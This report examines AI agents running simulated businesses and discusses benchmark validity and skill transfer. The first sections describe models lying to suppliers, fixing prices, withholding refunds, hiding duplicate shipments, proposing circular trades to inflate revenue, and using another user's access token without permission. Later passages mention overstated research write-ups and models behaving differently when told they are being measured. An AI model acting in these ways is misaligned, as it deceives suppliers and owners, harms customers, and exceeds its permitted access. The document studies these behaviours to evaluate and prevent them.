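On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier to get a lower price. It had paid its existing supplier $1.35 per soda and had asked for a lower price, which the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have dealt with that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

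Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month from them alone. It had also been ordering from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and competitors. It hid duplicate shipments from the supplier and wrote this into its notes as a policy. Note-taking tools help an agent stay coherent, but a note like this can also prolong misconduct, because the agent may follow it long after the original decision has left its context window.

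The table summarises the findings for seven models.

| Model | Lied to suppliers | Fixed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No cases found | Yes, but less than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5 | No | Sometimes |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.7 | Yes | No |

A model that avoids one kind of misconduct may still engage in another, so a test for cartels alone would have detected no misconduct by Opus 5.5.

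### Does misconduct pay?

Petersson's remark that more ruthless models made more money in tests is only partly right. Lying clearly worked for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 in single negotiations, but the most dishonest model often lost. Opus 4.7 ignored all of the hundreds of refund requests it received and made less money in the arena than GPT-5.5, which paid every refund requested of it. Fable 5 finished behind both of its competitors.

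GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly won the July 2026 arena round. It paid customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. Refusing every refund would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's balance by about 9% if nothing else had changed. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest solo score until November, never lied, according to Andon Labs.

Opus 4.8 stopped lying to suppliers and earned much less than Opus 4.7, but it also had problems that didn't come from being honest. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and its invented quotes may account for some of the gap in earnings. But Opus 4.8 also sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left its machine mostly empty. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, possibly because it then filled its context window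 less often and remembered more.

These comparisons show that an honest agent can win, but the models also differ in skill, so the comparisons don't measure how much a given model would gain by lying. GPT-5.6 Sol could have made even more money by refusing refunds, so the incentive to refuse them remains.

### Inflated accounts in a coffee supply chain

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain in which researchers can study the kinds of misconduct that need a willing partner. Researchers from the Japanese company Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA published the benchmark in June and have since tested models from the autumn.

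Six agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. Each firm starts with $7,000 in cash and tries to maximise its own net income. Farmers sell green coffee beans to roasters, who sell roasted coffee to retailers, but any firm may trade with any other. A buyer offers a price, a quantity and a payment date up to 90 days away, and the seller accepts or rejects it. Roasted coffee expires after 21 days. Each command takes half an hour of a ten-hour working day, so an agent can issue at most 20 a day.

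In the main test, the model under evaluation runs one roaster and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the goods sold.

| | Net income | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $35,560 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $45,778 | 40% |
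| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $37,276 | 24% |
| Rule-based baseline | $3,163 | $20,735 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $32,338 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $23,125 | 8% |

Sonnet 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is too small to mean much, because Sonnet 5.5's results had a standard deviation of $3,541. The table also shows that revenue is a poor proxy for profit, since Opus 5.5 had slightly more revenue than Sonnet 5.5 but only about a third of its net income.

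Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a revenue target, because pressure to meet them is a common cause of accounting fraud in human firms. GPT-6 Astra proposed circular trades, in which the roasters would sell goods back and forth at inflated prices.

Suppose two roasters each have a batch of coffee that cost $600 and would sell to a retailer for $900. They sell their batches to each other for $2,000 each. Neither has gained any cash or reached any coffee drinkers, but each can report $2,000 in revenue and, after subtracting the $600 cost, $1,400 in profit.

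CoffeeBench removes most of this profit when it closes the books. It values leftover stock at the recent market price or what the firm paid, whichever is lower, and it calculates the market price without counting trades between firms that have sold to each other. In the example, each roaster must write its $2,000 batch down to $900, which cancels $1,100 of the $1,400 profit. The $2,000 of revenue remains, so the trade still helps each firm reach a revenue target.

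Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every circular trade that GPT-6 Astra proposed, but other models often accepted, so whether the fraud went ahead depended on the partner as well as the proposer. An owner who tests an agent only with honest partners could miss its willingness to join a fraud that another agent proposes.

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour here is surprising, given its clean record with suppliers in Vending-Bench. One possible explanation is that a circular trade misleads people outside the negotiation who read the accounts, such as an owner or a lender, but deceives neither of the firms involved. The new target also matters, since a vending agent scored on its bank balance gains nothing by swapping goods at inflated prices. A model's good conduct under one measure is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

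### Does the prompt invite it?

An agent told to do whatever it takes could reasonably conclude that its owner has waived the usual limits, and a threat of shutdown adds pressure. A shop owner who gives milder instructions might see much less misconduct than Andon Labs did.

The prompt's wording alone can't explain the misconduct, because GPT-5.5 paid refunds and quoted real prices under the same instructions that led Opus 4.7 to do neither. Misconduct also occurs without extreme instructions. CoffeeBench gives its agents the rules and the scoring but no advice on strategy, and GPT-6 Astra still proposed sham trades. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to submit a change to a software project but didn't give it the necessary login. The model found another user's access token and used it without permission.

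A manager might also tell a sales team to "do whatever it takes" without meaning that fraud is acceptable. An agent that takes the phrase literally is unsafe to use, even if the phrase partly explains what it did.

### Simulated victims and ordinary bluffing

The models may also misbehave because they believe no real people are affected. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. If that was its real reason, it might treat actual customers better.

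This defence works only if the model can reliably distinguish a simulation from a real business. An agent in a real shop also sees its customers as lines of text, so it could wrongly decide that they are simulated. Fable 5's reasoning was also inconsistent. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it because an agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It would not have needed deniability if it had thought that nothing in the simulation mattered.

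Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. It may instead avoid acts with an obvious criminal name. Price-fixing is easier to describe as something respectable, as the model did.

Real businesses can provide better evidence here. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own business ideas and compete for profit in the real world. The early businesses have had few customers, so they provide little evidence so far of how the models treat them. One of these businesses, Santa Picked Up, has made four sales and lost $177.

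Another defence, which is reasonable for some tactics, is that human traders bluff every day and owners should decide how hard their agents bargain. Any supplier will recognise "I can't go above $1" as an opening move. But a supplier may rely on a false claim about a competitor's price, as one did when it matched Opus 5.5's invented quote. An owner also can't authorise an agent to fix prices or leave refunds unpaid, since the money belongs to the customers.

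Agents may also do these things far more often than a person would. Someone who invents a price quote once a month may never face consequences, but an agent that does so in every negotiation gives suppliers many chances to discover it by talking to each other. If they did, the owner would lose discounts that the agent had obtained honestly and might face legal claims.

### Would explicit rules help?

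If unstated limits are the problem, owners can state them, but the evidence on how well this works is mostly indirect. In one run, Opus 4.8 noticed that it had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, found no rule against coordinating prices, and went ahead. In another case, it thought collusion was probably against the rules and declined. So a clear rule would probably have prevented at least some of its cartels.

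Andon Labs noted, however, that Opus 4.8 seemed to decline out of fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Restraint based on fear depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a lie saves $35 and the supplier has a 5% chance of discovering it. A penalty deters an agent that cares only about money when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the lie

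The penalty would have to exceed $700, and an agent that expected nobody to check would ignore it.

A single added sentence can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models that a test environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence mentioned measurement but didn't forbid anything, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5.2 would obey a rule when it thought nobody was watching.

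Rules may also fail. The office vending agents gave discounts after their instructions explicitly forbade it. Fable 5 wrote its own rule against price-fixing, then gave the practice another name. A rule that describes the action, such as "do not discuss prices with competitors", is harder to evade than one that forbids "collusion", because the agent can't get around it by renaming the action.

A direct test would start copies of a model from the same point, some with the original prompt and some with such a rule added, and count the lies, unpaid refunds and messages about prices. It would need more than 12 runs with each prompt, because with only 12, even a difference of 9 cartels versus 4 could be due to chance.

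The harness can enforce some limits without relying on the model to follow them. It could automatically pay refund requests below $10 and hold any email to a competitor until a person has read it. It could also compare each price the agent attributes to another supplier with the emails the agent has received, which would have caught Opus 5.5's claim to be paying $1.00 for soda. This check would be less effective for Fable 5, which told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower" but gave no figure.

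## Whether competence carries over from one task to another

GPT-6 Astra dealt honestly with suppliers in one simulation but proposed sham trades in another, so its good conduct did not carry over. Skill may not carry over either, which matters to anyone using an agent to run a shop, because companies publish many more scores for programming than for shopkeeping. Petersson says the main purpose of Vending-Bench has recently become testing whether models trained heavily on long programming tasks can also do something as different as running a business.

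### What would count as transfer

Transfer is the carrying over of skill gained on one kind of task to another kind. For a task A that a model practises and a task B that it doesn't,

transfer from A to B = score on B after training on A − score on B without that training

Testing for transfer requires comparing the same model's scores with and without the training. Published results rarely allow this comparison, and two other things can look like transfer.

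Newer models are better at nearly everything. The best Vending-Bench 2 score tripled between November 2025 and November 2026, and programming scores rose over the same period. Both could have risen even if competence in one did not carry over to the other, because companies may have trained their models on both programming and business, or trained larger models on more data.

Two tests can also share sub-skills. In the first Vending-Bench, o3-mini lost most of a run because it wrote its tool requests as ordinary text. Practice at programming would probably fix that, because coding agents use the same kind of request, and the model's business score would jump even though it would be no better at pricing cola. Once its requests worked, further programming practice might not raise the score at all.

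The cleanest comparison would start with three copies of one model. One copy gets extra training on programming, another gets the same amount on running businesses, and the control gets the same amount on something unrelated, such as translation. All three then run the same simulated shop many times with the same harness. Suppose the control averages $4,000, the programming copy $6,000 and the business copy $12,000. Programming practice has then supplied a quarter of what direct practice did:

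(6,000 − 4,000) / (12,000 − 4,000) = 0.25

The tester could check for shared sub-skills by repeating the runs with a harness that repairs faulty tool requests. If the programming copy's lead over the control shrinks from $2,000 to $500, most of the lead came from making fewer faulty tool requests.

An AI company could do this with its own models. Outsiders mostly have to work from finished models whose training they know little about.

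### The argument that programming skill won't be enough

The case against easy transfer goes as follows:

1. Training mostly improves skills whose results a computer can check quickly.
2. Running an operation depends on judgements whose results arrive late and are noisy.
3. Skill of the checkable kind does not supply skill at those judgements.
4. So a model can become a much better programmer without becoming a much better operator.

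The speed of checking matters because reinforcement learning trains a model through many scored attempts. For example, a model attempts a bug fix, software runs the project's tests, and the model gets a reward if they pass. This can take minutes, so a company can repeat it many thousands of times.

Compare a shop that wants to know which of two pricing policies is better. Suppose one earns $5 a day more on average, but daily profit varies with a standard deviation of $50. To see the difference at two standard errors, the shop has to run each policy for n days, where

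2 × 50 × √(2/n) = 5

This gives n = 800, or more than two years per policy. By then the customers and competitors will have changed.

A simulator avoids much of this delay. It can run a year of trading in hours, restart from the same day, and give an exact bank balance at the end. Companies do train models in simulators, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. The premise about training therefore describes an industry habit that could change, although a model trained in a simulator learns to deal only with the kinds of customers its designers thought of.

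Many of the failures described so far had quick, clear feedback, so it's also an exaggeration to say that operations depend on slow and noisy judgements. Nobody came to open the shop, the kitchen had no stove for the eggs, and the simulator rejected an order to load goods that the warehouse didn't have. A model trained to read error messages and fix their cause should get better at handling such failures. The claim is more accurate for decisions such as what kind of shop to open, which probably affected Luna's finances far more than its faulty rotas did.

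The disagreement is mostly about whether learning checkable skills, such as programming, also teaches the others. A programmer hunting for a bug has to form a hypothesis, look for evidence that would refute it, and avoid trusting a misleading log. A business operator has to do the same when sales fall. Models are also trained on a great deal of writing about business, and practice at programming might help them use it. On the other hand, the Stockholm café agent made its mistake about opening hours by failing to consider how its sales data had come about, and test suites don't usually check for that.

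One error by one agent can't decide the matter, and the argument can't either without measurements.

### Doing a task and knowing its cost

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between how well their five models did the tasks and how well they estimated the remaining cost, so each measure accounts for about 12% of the variance in the other. They conclude that budget awareness is a distinct ability.

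The figure is less reliable than it looks because the paper describes it inconsistently. The introduction gives it as the correlation between task success and the share of intervals containing the true cost. Later passages give it as the correlation between task success and judging whether the task is feasible, and then as the correlation between those two kinds of estimate. The paper also says the figure covers 20 combinations of model and environment, but only 15 can be included because Warehouse, one of the four environments, has no success rate. In the published results for those 15, task success has a correlation of 0.44 with interval accuracy and 0.45 with feasibility judgements, each accounting for about 20% of variance.

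Pooling the environments also hides part of the relationship between success rate and interval accuracy. Every model succeeded less often in Sokoban than in Search-R1, but four of the five gave more accurate intervals in Sokoban. This difference between the tasks is not evidence of whether better models are better estimators. Comparing each model only with the others in the same environment raises the correlation to about 0.72.

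Most of the within-environment correlation between success rate and interval accuracy comes from one model, Qwen3 235B, which had the lowest success rate in all three environments and the lowest interval accuracy in two of them. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.27, and with only 12 results left, the true value could easily be zero or twice as high.

Very weak models tend to be bad at both completing tasks and estimating the resources those tasks need, as one would expect if models differ in overall quality. Among the four stronger models, success rate was a poor predictor of how accurately a model estimated those resources. On SWE-bench, for example, GPT-5.2 had the lowest success rate of the four but the most accurate estimated intervals.

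The same study includes a more direct test of transfer, because the researchers trained small models on one task and tested them on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Reward on the training task | Reward on the new task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Search-R1 | Qwen3-4B | 0.143 | 0.052 | 36% |
| Sokoban | Search-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.155 | 0.026 | 17% |
| Search-R1 | Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.258 | 0.090 | 35% |

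The share kept does not measure transfer as defined above, because the comparison leaves out each model's reward on the new task before any training. The rewards reported for untrained models on these two tasks are all below 0.03, so at least two of the three cases probably showed some gain.

But the gain may have little to do with estimating costs. In two cases, none of the intervals on the new task contained the true cost, so the models can't have earned their reward through accurate intervals. Always answering "impossible" would have earned 0.1 on a balanced test, more than any of the three earned on the new task. Lin and colleagues suggest that what carried over was the output format, a basic sub-skill that the tasks share.

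The result is good evidence that narrow training doesn't give a small model a general ability to estimate the resources a task needs. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, which are far larger and train on a much wider variety of tasks. A model may need that variety to learn the general skill, since one trained only on Sokoban can do well by memorising how long Sokoban takes.

### What happened when Anthropic dropped its business training

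Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did far worse than its predecessor on Vending-Bench 2. Petersson said the team first suspected a fault in the benchmark, but later settled on the explanation that Anthropic had removed a part of the model's training meant to develop business skills.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 confirms this and explains why. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, but left this out of Opus 4.8 after finding that the training had contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 did worse in business because scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated less well.

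The training that Opus 4.8 lacked covered those abilities. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's other tests, including software engineering. If programming skill carried over to commercial tasks, Opus 4.8 should have done at least as well as Opus 4.7 on them without that training.

However, the scores at two levels of reasoning effort suggest that something else was also going on.

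| | Max effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Opus 4.8 finished $7,945 behind Opus 4.7 at Max effort, but $2,184 behind at High effort. Opus 4.7 did better when it thought longer, while Opus 4.8 did worse. Andon Labs found that at Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to compact its context more than twice as often. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, some with nearly the same name. Losing context that often could make an agent do badly even if it had kept its business training.

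With each model at its better level, a gap of $5,150 remains. The missing training may account for much of it, but the two models differ in other ways, and Anthropic didn't publish a version of Opus 4.8 with that training restored. Such a version would have come close to the three-copy experiment.

AutomationBench, another test in the same document, complicates this finding. The test, from the software company Zapier, puts an agent in a simulated company with 47 applications and gives it one instruction, such as a job in sales or finance. The agent has to find the right tools, follow several layers of company policy and avoid planted distractions. It passes only if every required change to the records is correct. Opus 4.8 scored 15.5%, up from 9.9% for Opus 4.7.

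So the model got better at one kind of business task while getting worse at another. AutomationBench resembles programming in that the instructions are explicit and the records are right or wrong. Unlike the other test, it doesn't include anyone who spends weeks trying to sell the agent a worthless membership. This difference between the two business tests may matter more than the difference between business and programming. Skills can be uneven even within one simulated company, as when GPT-6.1 Sol earned the most in AutoVend while setting the worst prices.

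The training that Anthropic removed also shows that habits can spread along with skills. It was meant to make the agent a tougher negotiator, but it made the agent less honest. This kind of transfer harms the owner, yet it would look like a benefit if the agent were scored only on profit.

Later Claude models recovered. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on new training to improve business ability while keeping the model honest, so the recovery does not show that business skill emerges from general progress.

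### Agents that do the engineering but not the research

AI research allows another comparison because it combines programming, which models do very well, with deciding what is worth trying. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

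Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) measured a similar shortfall. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent one.

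The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon" used in a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The agent is more cost-effective than the person below that budget and less cost-effective above it.

METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It used interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates to work out that people need about 16 hours, at a cost of about $2,500, to make training 1% faster. At that rate, $10,000 would make training about 4% faster. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run on improving an already well-optimised program. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real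 progress.

The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR regards the human cost as very uncertain, and if people needed $5,000 for each 1%, the agents would look much better. But the results match METR's earlier observation that agents often beat people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones, which is discouraging for anyone who plans to give an agent a large budget and a broad goal.

These results only partly support the case against transfer. The speed of a training program and the gain from a new training method are both easy to measure, so slow or noisy feedback can't fully explain why the agents fell short. They could check each idea quickly but lacked good ones. The tests also demanded much more than running a shop does. Most professional programmers couldn't invent a new training method, whereas a café owner needs only to do roughly what other café owners do.

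Agents can also be very useful to researchers before they can do research alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's later investigation of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. But people at Anthropic can still choose the problems and throw out bad results, while an agent running a shop unsupervised doesn't have that help.

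### Why one number predicts so many scores

The evidence for broad transfer starts from the observation that a model which does well on one test usually does well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale by assuming that each model has one capability level C and each benchmark has a difficulty D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

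1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose level equals the difficulty scores 50%. With an illustrative a of 0.1, a model 10 points above it scores 73%. Fitting this formula to thousands of scores would work badly if programming, mathematics and general knowledge rose and fell independently.

Factor analysis tests the same idea without assuming that one number is enough. It looks for the smallest set of hidden factors that would reproduce the correlations between tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) reports an analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, in which three factors explained most of the differences: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Skills therefore cluster, but into more than one group. None of the tasks involved running anything for long.

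A common factor can appear even when practice at one task doesn't improve another. Suppose every company doubles its spending on training each year and divides it evenly between programming and business. Scores on both would rise together, producing a strong common factor, even if training in one never helped with the other. The correlation is still useful for prediction as long as companies keep training in the same way, but it fails when one of them changes how it trains, as Anthropic did.

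Tasks that a company did not train a model for provide better evidence of whether competence carries over. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained on. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. According to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, it also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Narrow practice does not easily explain these results, though a model that was not trained on a particular task may still have been trained on many related ones.

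ARC-AGI-3 goes further by placing a model in unfamiliar environments whose rules it has to work out for itself. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. He describes it as better both at exploring new environments and at learning how to explore them. A café operator needs these abilities too, but may have to wait weeks to learn whether a change was a good idea, whereas a puzzle level responds to every action immediately.

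### What a 27-hour task measures

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known evidence of general progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It timed people with relevant expertise, recorded how often each model succeeded, and fitted a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

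chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

The longest time horizon of any model was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimates a horizon of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and says horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on programming and optimisation. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is evidence that progress isn't limited to tasks that can be checked automatically.

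A 27-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on single tasks, each with a defined end, that would take a person 27 hours. The agent may finish in far less time, so the figure doesn't show that it can run a shop for 27 hours. If b is 1, a model with this horizon reaches 80% success on tasks of under 7 hours and 95% only on tasks of about 85 minutes or less.

The tasks also lack several things that make operations hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between the original tasks and real work. All the tasks could be scored automatically, and none involved other agents. Few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. So they rarely or never tested how an agent handles scarce money, dishonest suppliers or a bad order it can't take back. Still, staying on track through a day's worth of programming is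 part of what a long-running agent needs, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the horizons are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most office workers.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that skill at tidy programming tasks carries over only partly to messy ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on the companies' real research than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If skill carries over only partly within technical work, it is unlikely to carry over fully to running a café.

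### When a general score helps

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress. But Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The table compares three leading models on programming, business workflows and running a simulated business.

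| | FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | AutomationBench (workflows) | Vending-Bench 2 (business) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 51.4% | $9,628 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 41.4% | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 53.9% | $16,484 |

The three models rank in opposite orders on programming and on running the business, so a lead of a few points in programming doesn't guarantee a lead in business. The table doesn't show that models that are better at programming are worse at running a business, because a reversal among three models would happen by chance one time in six, and Fable 5.2's suspicion that it was in a simulation probably lowered its balance.

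Models that score about the same overall can still differ widely on a particular professional job. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the two models roughly tie on its general index. But by OpenAI's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra passes a set of legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2. It also scores 5.5 percentage points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. OpenAI chose which results to publicise, so its model's advantage in other work may be smaller.

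These comparisons and the general index are compatible because they cover different ranges of ability. Grok 4.7 did far better on Vending-Bench 2 than Grok 4.3, and almost any test of general ability would have ranked the newer model higher. The leading models in any given month are much closer in general ability, so differences in their training, caution and use of memory can easily outweigh a few points of it. Such differences may also explain why a small model outlasted a much larger relative in EnterpriseArena, though that result could be due to chance.

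An owner whose agent runs on a year-old model can therefore expect a current one to do better, whatever the reason for the improvement. A general score helps much less in choosing between two current models, and the owner would learn more by trying both on the shop's own work. Even an ordinary upgrade carries some risk. An owner who replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 because of its other scores would have got a model that was better at programming but easier to cheat.

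## Designing tests of operational competence

An owner choosing between two models to run a shop needs a test of how well each would run it. A test's construct validity is the degree to which its scores are evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. A driving test in an empty car park measures steering well, but it's poor evidence of how someone drives in traffic. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 53% of the benchmarks came with some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

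### What a bank balance measures

A test of operational competence has content validity if it covers the important parts of that ability. Vending-Bench 2 scores an agent on its bank balance after a simulated year of running a vending machine. The agent has to manage stock, prices and suppliers, but there is no payroll or kitchen, so a high balance is little evidence that it can schedule staff.

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast results elsewhere, and one pair of results is worrying. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models each run a simulated cross-border trading shop for 30 days, starting with $80,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, with an average final net worth of $188,488. The same model ran Andon Labs' café in Stockholm and lost nearly $6,000 before fixed costs between March and early June, according to Petersson's slides. One café can't refute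 a benchmark, and the two agents had different harnesses. But the shop agent could look up nearly everything it needed with a tool, while the café agent had to ask people what was in the kitchen.

A low balance can also come from an agent that isn't trying to make money. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, tested this by giving a seller agent in a simulated hotel market three prompts of increasing commercial pressure. Under the strongest prompt, the seller asked buyers about their budgets and other private details more often than under the standard prompt, but its average profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8. They used only three buyers and two runs for each, so the fall may be due to chance. Still, the check takes little effort and is worth running whenever agents are scored on profit. If a stronger instruction to earn money doesn't raise profits, the score may reflect how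 the agent interprets its role as much as how well it trades.

### A score with no maximum

Unlike an exam score of 90%, the best balance so far on Vending-Bench 2, $16,484, doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. Andon Labs therefore estimated what good play would earn and arrived at roughly $63,000, based on $206 a day for 302 days. The other 63 days of the simulated year presumably allow for learning what sells.

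Nobody has played the year to check the $63,000 estimate. It is also sensitive to the daily figure, since an error of $50 a day would change the total by about $15,000, nearly as much as the leading model's whole balance. If good play earned $103 a day, the leading model would be more than halfway to the resulting total. The estimate suggests that the test isn't close to its limit, but it is too uncertain to show that the leading model reaches a quarter of human performance.

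The market also has no clear upper limit, because the suppliers are language models and an agent might talk one of them into an absurdly low price. E-Commerce Bench (Fan et al.) instead runs negotiations through a deterministic engine built on real platform data, which makes results easier to reproduce.

Pan and colleagues wrote six complete strategies as programs and ran them in the same market as the models, which gives a better reference than a calculation. The programs could use only information available to the agents. The best program finished with $436,195, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 43% of that net worth. Gemini made only 30% as much profit, which excludes the $80,000 that both started with. Gemini and two other models beat the weakest program, which finished with about $127,000. Reporting only the comparison with the best program makes the models look much worse than reporting the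 comparisons with all six.

### People, programs and doing nothing

Comparing an agent with people is the most direct evidence of whether it could replace a manager, but it's slow. The one person who played the original Vending-Bench got through 67 simulated days in five hours, so a full year at that pace would take about 27 hours, and thirty such runs would take more than 800. One person can't do all thirty, because anyone who has played once already knows the market. Human results so far come from one to three people per benchmark.

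A rule-based baseline costs almost nothing to repeat, and it shows whether the model adds anything that a short program couldn't. But the people who write the baseline often know the simulator, which gives them an advantage. Pan and colleagues built both the market and the six strategies, so they probably knew what kinds of behaviour the market rewards. To reduce this advantage, a tester could give the job of writing the baseline to someone who has read only the agents' instructions. At the least, the program should see only what the agents can, as AutoVend's did.

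Testers should also work out what an agent would get by doing nothing. In Business Arena, a shop that never traded would pay $200 a day in overheads and finish with about $74,000. Six of the 15 models averaged less than that. The usual comparison with the starting capital would treat a final $75,000 as a failure, even though it is slightly better than doing nothing.

### How many runs are enough

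Three or five runs reveal very little about the risk of ruin. An agent with a 45% chance of going bankrupt in any one run would get through five runs without a bankruptcy about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Five clean runs therefore only just exclude a bankruptcy rate of 45% at the 95% level. In general, after n runs without a bankruptcy, the highest rate that remains plausible is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a bankruptcy | Highest plausible rate |
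|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Fifty-nine runs of Vending-Bench 2 would cost about $48,000 with GPT-6 Astra, at $810 per run, and about $6,000 with GPT-6 Sol. Many academic groups can't afford the first figure, but it is small compared with what an AI company spends on training, so the cost doesn't justify fewer runs by a company that plans to sell the agent as a shop manager.

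Comparing averages requires a different calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

7.84 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

runs of each, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their results. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. For coding agents on SWE-bench, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) puts the requirement at about 9 runs each for a difference of two percentage points and 36 for one point.

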